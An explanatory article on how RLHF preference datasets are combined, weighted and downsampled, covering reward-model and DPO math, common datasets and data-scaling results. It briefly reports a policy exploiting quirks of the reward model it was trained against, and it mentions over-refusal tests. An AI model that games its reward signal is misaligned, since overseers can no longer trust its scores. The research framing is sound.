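# Preference-data mixtures and dataset size in RLHF: how combining sources and downsampling change trained assistants

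## How preference comparisons train an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can check. Each judgement is recorded as a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A preference dataset is a collection of such pairs from one source or collection procedure. Developers often train on several datasets together, and these differ so much in size, authorship and judging that how much they take from each can change the resulting assistant.

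The standard procedure, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score responses in line with the recorded preferences. Finally, they adjust the SFT model, called the policy during this step, so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers commonly combine it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics.

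### From one pair to a reward model

Lambert illustrates style with a prompt from someone who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One reply briskly tells them to practise and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run before bed. If a judge prefers the warmer reply, the pair consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, without the judge's reasons.

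The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two such scores into a probability that a judge prefers the first response:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r_\phi(x,y_c))}{\exp(r_\phi(x,y_c)) + \exp(r_\phi(x,y_r))} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

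The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt.

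Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the preference data and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs drawn from it. If the reward model scores both replies to the nervous speaker equally, the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If it puts the warm reply ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the brisk reply ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. The size of the correction is proportional to the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer, so it is about six times as large when the brisk reply is ahead by 1 as when the warm reply is ahead by 2. Easy pairs therefore soon have little effect on the model, while a mislabeled pair can keep causing large corrections in the wrong direction.

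Lambert writes that developers most commonly make a single pass through the data, because further passes risk overfitting. The same risk limits how many times a developer can repeat a small dataset.

### Training the policy with PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on its own responses, scored by the reward model. The objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is:

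$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. $D_\pi$ is a set of prompts without stored responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

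The policy writes a new reply to the nervous speaker, and the reward model scores it. At every token (a word or fragment of a word), the algorithm subtracts a small penalty based on how far the policy's probability for that token has moved from the reference model's. A separate network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the response. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others, and it limits how far each update can go.

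The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and checked the scores with the other. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the reward model it was trained against, which gave it higher scores than the other model did.

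During PPO, the policy learns from on-policy responses, meaning those it has written itself, rather than from the two original replies. Those replies shaped the reward model, and PPO may reuse their prompt. A preference dataset can therefore affect PPO separately through its judgements and its prompts, and a developer can combine sources in different proportions for each.

### Training on the pairs directly with DPO

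Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the PPO objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses, which is hopeless. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

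$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting into the reward-model loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

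At the start, the policy equals the reference, both ratios are 1, and the loss on the presentation pair is 0.69, the same as for a reward model that scores both replies equally. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the warm reply by 2 and lowers that of the brisk one by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$. The implied reward gap is then $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, and the loss drops to 0.47. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it would drop by the same amount if both replies became less likely, as long as the brisk reply's log-probability fell by 5 more than the warm one's.

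DPO learns from stored responses, usually generated by other models, so their source matters more directly than in PPO. Rafailov and colleagues intended the pairs to come from the SFT model. When a public dataset's SFT model is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data.

DPO's appeal is that it trains faster than PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that generating fresh responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, and one of their standard PPO runs lasted 60 hours. Because PPO was so slow, they cut their larger datasets to 60,908 pairs before comparing the two algorithms.

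### How researchers measure the result

Held-out accuracy is how often a reward model correctly ranks unseen pairs from its own dataset. Guessing gives 50%, and the ceiling is usually well below 100% because the test labels are disputable. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who made the labels. Accuracy also isn't comparable across datasets. In the same study, one reward model scored 74% on pairs from the earliest assistant, 70% on pairs from a version that picked the best of several drafts, and 67% on pairs from models already trained with RLHF. Its scores fell because the responses had improved and become harder to tell apart.

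*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports both held-out accuracy and results on RewardBench, a public test of reward models on pairs from many sources, to check whether a reward model works beyond its own data. RewardBench has sections for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, plus one drawn from older preference datasets that counts half as much as each of the others. RewardBench was useful in 2024, when the reward models of Ivison and colleagues scored between 61 and 80. By 2025 the best models scored above 95%, and Wang and colleagues judged the test no longer relevant for them. They also pointed to flaws in the test. The chosen and rejected answers in its mathematics section are formatted differently, so a reward model can learn to tell them apart without doing any mathematics. GPT-4 also decided some of the "correct" preferences in hard chat, which favours reward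 models trained on its judgements. Wang and colleagues instead reported their results on two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

Best-of-N sampling comes closer to actual use. A researcher samples N responses to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Ivison and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from one SFT model and had every reward model score the same 16, so any difference in the results came from the scoring alone. This method doesn't train the policy, so it takes little compute, but it also doesn't test the reward model against a policy that is learning to exploit it.

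Ivison and colleagues tested the finished policy, the model users interact with, on eleven benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They averaged within each category and then across the six. One of the safety tests, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts alongside 200 unsafe ones, so a model loses marks for over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request. An average like this can hide a large loss in one category behind small gains elsewhere. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, scores kept rising on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test that GPT-4 marks, while scores on grade-school mathematics fell. Their reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so GPT-4 judged both the training data and the benchmark. They also found that better scores on RewardBench and best-of-N carried over only weakly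 to the trained policy, so it matters which of these measures a claim about preference data rests on.

### The datasets that recur

Most published comparisons use a small set of public datasets. The sizes below are those Ivison and colleagues used after removing ties and malformed examples, except that the sizes of the two later HelpSteer releases come from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
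|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | Anthropic's own models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 17 models, from Pythia-12B to GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | Language models | Human annotators |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | Language models | Three to five human annotators per pair |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 17 models | Three to five human annotators per pair, with specialists for science, code and languages |
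| Nectar | 180,099 | Language models | GPT-4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 20,465 (2023 release); 34,269 (2024 release) | Language models on a public comparison site | Volunteer users of the site |
| StackExchange | 500,000 (a random subset) | Users of question-and-answer sites | Votes by other users |

Of the four datasets that Shen and colleagues compared, PKU-SafeRLHF did best on the safety part of RewardBench. The Tülu 3 preference mix, from the Allen Institute for AI, blends several sources, so it has no single author or judge.

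A preference dataset's size depends on which pairs are counted and which version is used. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts and counted 340,025 possible pairs. The table's figure of 60,908 comes from a commonly used cleaned version.

"Chosen" does not mean the same thing in every row either. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and in the version that Ivison and colleagues preferred, the average of the four scores determines which response is labeled chosen. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers used their own idea of helpfulness in one set of conversations, and in another they tried to provoke the model and marked the more *harmful* reply. StackExchange votes may reflect correctness, wit or who answered first. Training on the pooled data applies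 the same loss to all of these judgments, as if they were the same kind of evidence.

### What a developer can vary

After choosing the algorithm, a developer still controls the number of pairs, the quality of their labels, and the mixture weights, which are the shares of training examples drawn from each dataset.

A fixed annotation budget forces a tradeoff between the number of labelled pairs and the quality of their labels. Wang and colleagues collected at least three judgements for each of their 40,476 samples, more than 121,000 in all, and discarded samples on which the annotators differed too widely. The same number of judgements, with only one per pair, would have labelled a dataset three times as large, but with more label noise (pairs whose recorded preference differs from the judgement the label was meant to capture).

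Training on a mixture of datasets minimises the weighted loss $\sum_k w_k\mathcal{L}_k$, where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the average loss on dataset $k$, $w_k$ is that dataset's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Proportional mixing pools the datasets as they are, so $w_k = n_k/\sum_j n_j$, where $n_k$ is the number of pairs in dataset $k$. Uniform mixing gives each of $K$ datasets the weight $1/K$, regardless of size. If training uses $B$ examples in total, dataset $k$ supplies $w_kB$ of them, and each of its pairs appears $w_kB/n_k$ times on average.

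Pooling HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer gives 228,708 preference pairs. The table shows what happens when a developer can use only 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Proportional share | Pairs, proportional | Pairs, uniform | Times each pair appears, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.3% | 42,219 | 20,303 | 0.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 26.6% | 16,221 | 20,303 | 0.33 |
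| HelpSteer | 4.1% | 2,469 | 20,303 | 2.19 |

Under proportional mixing, the judgements of HH-RLHF's crowdworkers dominate, and HelpSteer has little influence. Uniform mixing has the opposite problem. HelpSteer has only 9,270 pairs to fill a quota of about 20,300, so the model trains on each one about 2.2 times instead of the usual once, including any that are mislabelled. Seven in eight HH-RLHF pairs go unused, so a HelpSteer judgement carries about 17 times the weight of an HH-RLHF judgement. The developer could avoid the repetition by downsampling, which keeps a random subset of each larger dataset to match the size of the smallest, but this leaves 27,810 pairs and discards 88% of the pool.

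Many mixtures fall somewhere in between. For their largest reward-model dataset, Ivison and colleagues capped HH-RLHF, StackExchange and Nectar at 60,908 pairs each, to match UltraFeedback. They then added all of HelpSteer and 6,949 pairs of mathematics solutions, for a total of 259,851 pairs. The cap reduced StackExchange's share from 55% to 23% and raised UltraFeedback's from 7% to 23%. The 55% share would have been arbitrary, since the 500,000 StackExchange pairs were already a random subset of a larger collection. The proportions that proportional mixing preserves often depend on someone's budget or on when data collection stopped, so the method is less neutral than it can look.

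## Why developers combine datasets, and why some prefer less data

The size of a preference dataset depends largely on budget and timing, so developers have to decide how much of each one to use. Some pool every dataset that covers a skill they care about, because they expect gaps in coverage to do more damage than imperfect pairs. Others discard most of the available data and train on a small chosen set. A third group keeps a wide pool but weights each dataset or pair according to its measured effect on the trained model. Few developers follow any of these approaches strictly.

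### The case for pooling

No single preference dataset covers everything people ask of an assistant. An annotator who can tell which reply would better calm a nervous speaker may not notice that one of two sorting programs drops the last item in the list. *Think Twice* (2025), which presents a reward model that reasons about a pair of replies before judging it, gives a separate reason for each of its four data sources. HelpSteer3 supplies open-ended conversation in several languages, and Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K adds safety and instruction following. The other two cover code and mathematics. *Think Twice* argues that without such specialised pairs, reward models tend to learn style instead of correctness.

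The specialised datasets also get their labels differently. According to *RightDiff* (2026), which trains on a similar pool of about 109,000 pairs, Code-Preference-Pairs contains programs with deliberately inserted bugs and no comments that would reveal them. Math-Step-DPO-10K pairs correct solution steps with wrong ones. Because the labels in both datasets depend on correctness, they can counteract a preference for confident or well-formatted answers that a reward model learns from chat data.

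Even a large pool may not cover every task. Preference-700K, a widely used mixture, combines eight datasets on chat, safety and reasoning. *OpenGenAlign* (2025) adds its own preference pairs to a sample of that mixture because the paper studies open-ended answers based on long texts.

Pooling also prepares the reward model for responses that nobody has compared, which the policy keeps producing during PPO. Meta kept other organisations' data for its Llama 2 chat models partly for this reason. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Llama 2* that their reward models only had to judge Llama 2's own outputs. But they had seen no harm from the open datasets, and thought they could help the reward models generalise and make them harder to exploit.

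Combining datasets can also dilute the biases of one group of annotators. If one group picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, and three other groups of the same size have no such habit, the longer answer wins only 55% of the time in the pooled data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward bonus for length falls from $\log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$ to $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$. This assumes that the reward model can't identify which group judged a pair. If one group judged all the medical questions, the model could learn to favour long answers to medical questions.

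Dilution also requires the groups to have different habits. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of the same eight-dataset mixture, whose judges include paid annotators, Reddit users, safety experts and GPT-4. GPT-4 labelled at least three of the datasets, which together hold about 45% of the 796,391 pairs listed, so pooling dilutes its preferences much less than those of any one group of human annotators.

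### What developers put into their mixtures

For Llama 2, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own and had about 1.5 million more from seven open datasets. StackExchange supplied 1,038,480 of these, so proportional mixing would have given forum votes over a third of the training data. Touvron and colleagues also thought that one reward model would struggle to learn both helpfulness and safety. It would have to judge which answer was better and also recognise the prompts on which the better answer is a refusal. They therefore trained two reward models, each on its own mixture:

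- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, combined in equal parts with data sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the open datasets.
- The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture. That 10% especially helped the model rank pairs in which both responses were safe.

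The two scores came together only when Meta trained the policy. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, the combined reward was

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ was tagged as risky, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

followed by a rescaling step. A response to an ordinary question thus earned its reward for helpfulness unless the safety model scored it very low. With this arrangement Meta could change the data behind one score without disturbing the other, but it had to train and run two large reward models.

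In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) combined different sources of prompts more than different judges. For most of their data, they adapted UltraFeedback's method, using newer models to write the responses and GPT-4o to rate them. They labeled the response with the highest average rating as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected. They used the resulting pairs for DPO, with slightly different mixtures for their 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

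| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Share, 8B model | Share, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reused from supervised fine-tuning, responses from other models | 96,911 | 35.7% | 29.0% |
| Prompts reused from supervised fine-tuning, one response on-policy | 19,444 | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Earlier instructions with added constraints | 65,530 | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| WildChat (real user conversations), prompts with constraints | 10,792 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
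| WildChat, prompts seen in fine-tuning | 17,207 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| WildChat, new prompts | 82,783 | – | 24.8% |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | 15.3% | 12.5% |
| Persona instruction following | 19,890 | 7.3% | – |
| **Total** | | **271,409** | **334,302** |

The persona pairs teach the model to respect constraints, which are requirements that a response can visibly break, such as a word limit. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt served as the rejected answer to the original. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues made similar sets for mathematics and code but left them out, because neither improved the skill it targeted. They chose the mixtures by adding and removing sources, mostly on the 8B model, and looking for the best average score on their development tests without losing the targeted skills.

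Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller mixture of 82,000 pairs to train its reward model. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, after the team dropped pairs that annotators considered about equal. The team generated the remaining 36,000 or so by having a weaker model write the good answer and a stronger model write the bad one, in response to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. A reward model can't rank these pairs correctly just by recognising which answer came from the stronger model. When the team instead asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, the method failed.

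They also restricted the prompts for the reinforcement learning stage to those in the reward model's training data. Unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the reward model scored the responses inaccurately. They removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts because a program can check those answers more reliably in a later stage. Leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a competition test, by 2%. This weakens one argument for pooling datasets, since a developer who can check mathematical answers automatically has less need for a reward model that covers mathematics, although other developers still include it.

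Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) are among them. In *EnGRICH*, they trained generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one, on exactly 60,000 pairs.

| Domain | Datasets and pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with human critiques | HelpSteer3-Preference (12,000) | 20.0% |
| General assistance | Magpie-Pro-Llama-3.1 (8,000), OffsetBias (4,000), HelpSteer2 (3,000), Magpie-Pro (1,000) | 26.7% |
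| Mathematics | Math-Step-DPO-10K (8,000) | 13.3% |
| Code | Code-Preference-Pairs (6,000) | 10.0% |
| Safety | HH-RLHF safety pairs (4,000), WildGuard (2,000) | 10.0% |
| Instruction following | Tülu 3 instruction-following pairs (6,000) | 10.0% |
| Creative writing | LitBench-Train (6,000) | 10.0% |

These round numbers are quotas by domain, so the mixing is neither proportional nor uniform. The shares understate some domains because the HelpSteer3 portion is also a mixture. It contains 2,717 code pairs, 1,536 science and mathematics pairs, and 1,931 non-English or multilingual pairs. With those code pairs included, code makes up 14.5% of the total.

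### The case for selecting

Combined datasets often contain less variety than their list of sources suggests. Li and colleagues got five of the datasets in EnGRICH's table, including HelpSteer2, from the Skywork-80K collection. A developer who combined HelpSteer2 with Skywork-80K could therefore count some pairs twice. Prompts can also repeat within a single dataset. The eight-dataset mixture includes every possible UltraFeedback pair, so each UltraFeedback prompt appears about five times on average.

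Different datasets also contain much the same kinds of prompts. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the prompts in five public datasets. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, and were also the largest category in the two general-purpose datasets. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each accounted for only 2–6%. Merging these datasets therefore adds many more requests for information but few prompts of the rarer kinds. The language model also rated the quality of 35% of HelpSteer's prompts as average or worse, whereas it rated more than three quarters of the prompts in each of the other datasets as good or excellent.

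A more serious complaint is that some labels are wrong. When Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair with an independent reward model, it agreed with the recorded choice only 70–80% of the time in four of the five datasets. Agreement was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, where a bug gives a clearer reason to reject a response. Some of the remaining 20–30% are pairs with two nearly identical responses rather than labeling mistakes, and in others the reward model may be wrong. The reward model was itself trained on a mixture of preference datasets, so using it to select data depends on someone having pooled data earlier.

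Under the Bradley-Terry loss, wrong labels could matter even when they are a minority. Suppose the same kind of response is better in every one of a group of similar pairs. If all the labels are right, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens. If a quarter are wrong, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$, and even a better-trained model would be only 75% confident in the better response. *Less is More* (2025) bases its argument on a related problem in DPO, where noisy pairs shrink the model's parameters. It keeps pairs with a wide margin between the two responses, and it combines the margins from external reward models with the one implied by DPO to avoid relying on a single, fallible estimate.

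Other advocates of selection would keep very different pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours hard pairs, on which the implied rewards of the two responses are close, because the model has more to learn from them. This is consistent with the loss, which produces only small corrections on easy pairs. But a narrow gap can also mean that the label is wrong or that the responses are equally good. Pairs with wide margins have cleaner labels but teach the model less, so the better rule probably depends on how noisy the dataset is.

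Developers can also select data by relevance. Shen and colleagues argue that a larger dataset is no better than a smaller one that fits the task more closely. On this view, a developer building a safe assistant should look for good safety comparisons before adding another 100,000 general conversations.

Tülu 3 illustrates both the appeal and the limits of selecting data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues generated more than 66,000 pairs whose prompts contained checkable constraints, then ran a program to test whether each chosen response obeyed them. Only about 26,000 passed, so roughly three in five chosen responses broke an explicit instruction, although they might still have been better than the rejected ones. The final mixtures used the unfiltered set because filtering improved instruction following by only a point and slightly lowered the average score.

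### The case for weighting

A filter needs a rule for what makes a pair good, and such rules may be unreliable. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, argue that developers should instead judge a training example by its effect on the resulting model. They consider preference data especially suited to this approach because it mixes spam, bot-written responses, inconsistent judgements and legitimate differences in taste. Labels from AI judges add data but also bias. It is hard to write one rule that handles all of these well.

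Their formulation gives every training pair $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ of zero or more and minimises

$$L^w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss on one pair. The developer looks for weights that make the trained model perform best on a small, trusted set of examples from the target task. Pooling and selection are both special cases. Pooling everything sets each weight to 1, while selection allows only 0 and 1. Mixture weights fall in between, since all the pairs from one dataset share a weight.

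Developers want different things from their models, so the value of a preference pair depends on the developer's goal. EnGRICH's 6,000 comparisons of stories are useful for building a writing assistant but may not help with a coding tool. Sometimes these goals conflict, as Bai and colleagues found with helpfulness and harmlessness.

The value of preference data also depends on the model being trained. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues suspected that UltraFeedback suited their 70B model less well than their 8B model because models weaker than the 70B one had written most of its responses. Pairs can lose value as a model improves. During the Llama 2 project, Meta kept collecting comparisons of responses from its latest chat models so that the reward models would stay accurate on those models' responses. A fixed quality score for each pair would not reflect these changes.

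Supporters of weighting also have a practical objection to proportional mixing. *AutoMixAlign* (2025), which proposes adjusting the balance between tasks automatically, argues that proportional mixing favours larger datasets. In the eight-dataset mixture, UltraFeedback supplies 43% of the pairs. Using the cleaned version instead would reduce its share to 12%, even though the prompts would be largely the same.

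Developers usually correct such imbalances by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing time. The final DPO run for the 8B Tülu 3 model took 10 hours on eight GPUs. Testing every combination of the eight sources in its table would require 255 runs, or about 20,000 GPU-hours if each took as long as the final one. Finding the best proportions as well would take many more runs.

Measured weights are only useful if the target set reflects how people will use the assistant, though. A target set of a few hundred expert coding questions is a poor guide to how the assistant will treat a frightened user, and the resulting weights may reduce the influence of pairs that would have helped. Developers who adjust a mixture by hand to raise benchmark scores run the same risk, but an automatic method can fit the target much more closely. Combining a wide range of sources is safer when a developer doesn't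 know what users will ask.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about what extra preference pairs add. If a reward model keeps improving as its dataset grows, discarding pairs wastes paid-for information. If most of the gain comes from the first few thousand pairs, using a selected subset loses little, and the money would be better spent on new kinds of prompts or more careful labels. The answer could be different for held-out accuracy than for the trained assistant's behaviour.

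The effect of a dataset's size is also easy to confuse with the effect of its source. A dataset of 150,000 pairs may beat one of 10,000 because it is larger, or because its prompts and judges suit the test. Developers can separate these explanations by cutting both datasets to the same size. If the ranking stays the same, source matters more than size, and developers should choose datasets before considering how many pairs each contains.

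Wrong labels matter for every approach to dataset size, but to different degrees. Random errors that only make the reward model less confident don't change its rankings, and a large dataset can compensate for them. Errors that consistently favour long or flattering answers teach the model the wrong preference, and more data with the same fault won't correct it.

Even when noise harms training, filtering may not help, because a filter also removes good pairs and changes the balance of topics. A fair test compares the filtered set with the full dataset and with a random subset of the same size. If the random subset does as well as both, the dataset was redundant and the filter contributed nothing. The comparison should also include the resources needed to score every pair.

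Finally, sources may interfere with one another. If adding safety comparisons doesn't change how well a model codes and converses, pooling has little downside beyond the extra computing time. But if improving one task makes another worse, the developer has to decide how to balance them, by setting mixture weights or by training separate reward models as Meta did.

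## What a larger dataset adds

A reward model usually becomes more accurate on unseen pairs from its own source as its dataset grows, but each further gain takes about twice as much data as the one before. The first measurements date from 2020 to 2022 and come from models that developers no longer use. There is less evidence on whether the extra accuracy produces a better assistant, which depends partly on how hard the developer optimises against the reward model.

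### Accuracy per doubling

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size by about 1.8. The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added a little over 3 points. The last doubling took 32,000 new comparisons, four times as many as the first, for about the same gain.

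The largest datasets were nearing the point where more data would help little. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, was almost as accurate as a single human judge. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a sample of comparisons, so there was little room for a reward model to improve.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained models to search the web and answer questions with references. They trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons, and each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. Doubling the reward model's parameters added only about 0.4 points, although that trend was noisier. For summaries, by contrast, a bigger model had helped more than extra data. The WebGPT dataset was smaller than the summary dataset and the models went up to 175 billion parameters, so the reward models may have been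 limited by data rather than capacity.

Bai and colleagues expressed both effects in one formula for their helpfulness comparisons:

$$A \approx 72 + 1.5\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.7\,\log\frac{P}{100\ \text{billion}}$$

Here $A$ is held-out accuracy as a percentage, $D$ is the number of comparisons and $P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere it puts $\log(64)$ at about 4.2, which implies the natural logarithm. On that basis, doubling the data adds $1.5 \times 0.693$, or about 1 percentage point. Ten times the data adds about 3.5 points, while ten times the parameters adds only 1.6.

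| Study | What people compared | Comparisons used | Points per doubling of data | Points per doubling of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 8,000–64,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with references | Up to about 16,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful conversation | Up to about 96,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

For a reward model with 52 billion parameters, the formula gives 68.4% accuracy at 10,000 comparisons, 71.5% at 80,000 and 72.6% at 160,000. Reaching 80% would take about 22 million comparisons, a figure so far outside the range of the data that it is useful only as a sign of how flat the curve is. The formula also implies that Ivison and colleagues lost roughly 1.4 points of held-out accuracy when they cut HH-RLHF from 158,530 pairs to 60,908, if the rest of the dataset behaves like its helpfulness part.

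The formula may not hold for mixed data. Bai and colleagues fitted it to helpfulness data alone because accuracy grew more predictably there than on their full mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They thought this was probably because the harmlessness comparisons were a different kind of data. When they trained on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, the curves changed shape abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted. Mixing even two datasets from one laboratory disturbed the trend, so a developer who pools eight sources can't use the formula to predict what another 50,000 pairs will add.

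The effect of dataset size was measured by checking accuracy at points during a single pass through the data, rather than by training a separate model to completion on each subset. A model partway through a long run may differ from one tuned for a small dataset, so the resulting learning curve may understate what a small dataset can do.

### Gains on one dataset may not carry over

Shen and colleagues tested whether the extra accuracy extends beyond the dataset it came from. They used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena preferences and PKU-SafeRLHF, which ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 examples. They trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of each dataset. These models included a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already been through RLHF.

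More data improved reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, by amounts that depended on the dataset. SafeRLHF gave the largest average gain, between 2.4 and 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. HH-RLHF was much more redundant. A reward model needed only 10–25% of its pairs, depending on the model, to reach 95% of the accuracy it got from the whole dataset, compared with at least half for SafeRLHF.

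Measuring a subset's accuracy as a share of the full dataset's accuracy makes small subsets look slightly better than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. If the full dataset gives 70% accuracy, a subset that reaches 95% of that scores 66.5% and gets only about 83% of the improvement over guessing. Still, if a tenth of a dataset supplies most of the improvement, the other nine tenths cost far more for each point of accuracy they add.

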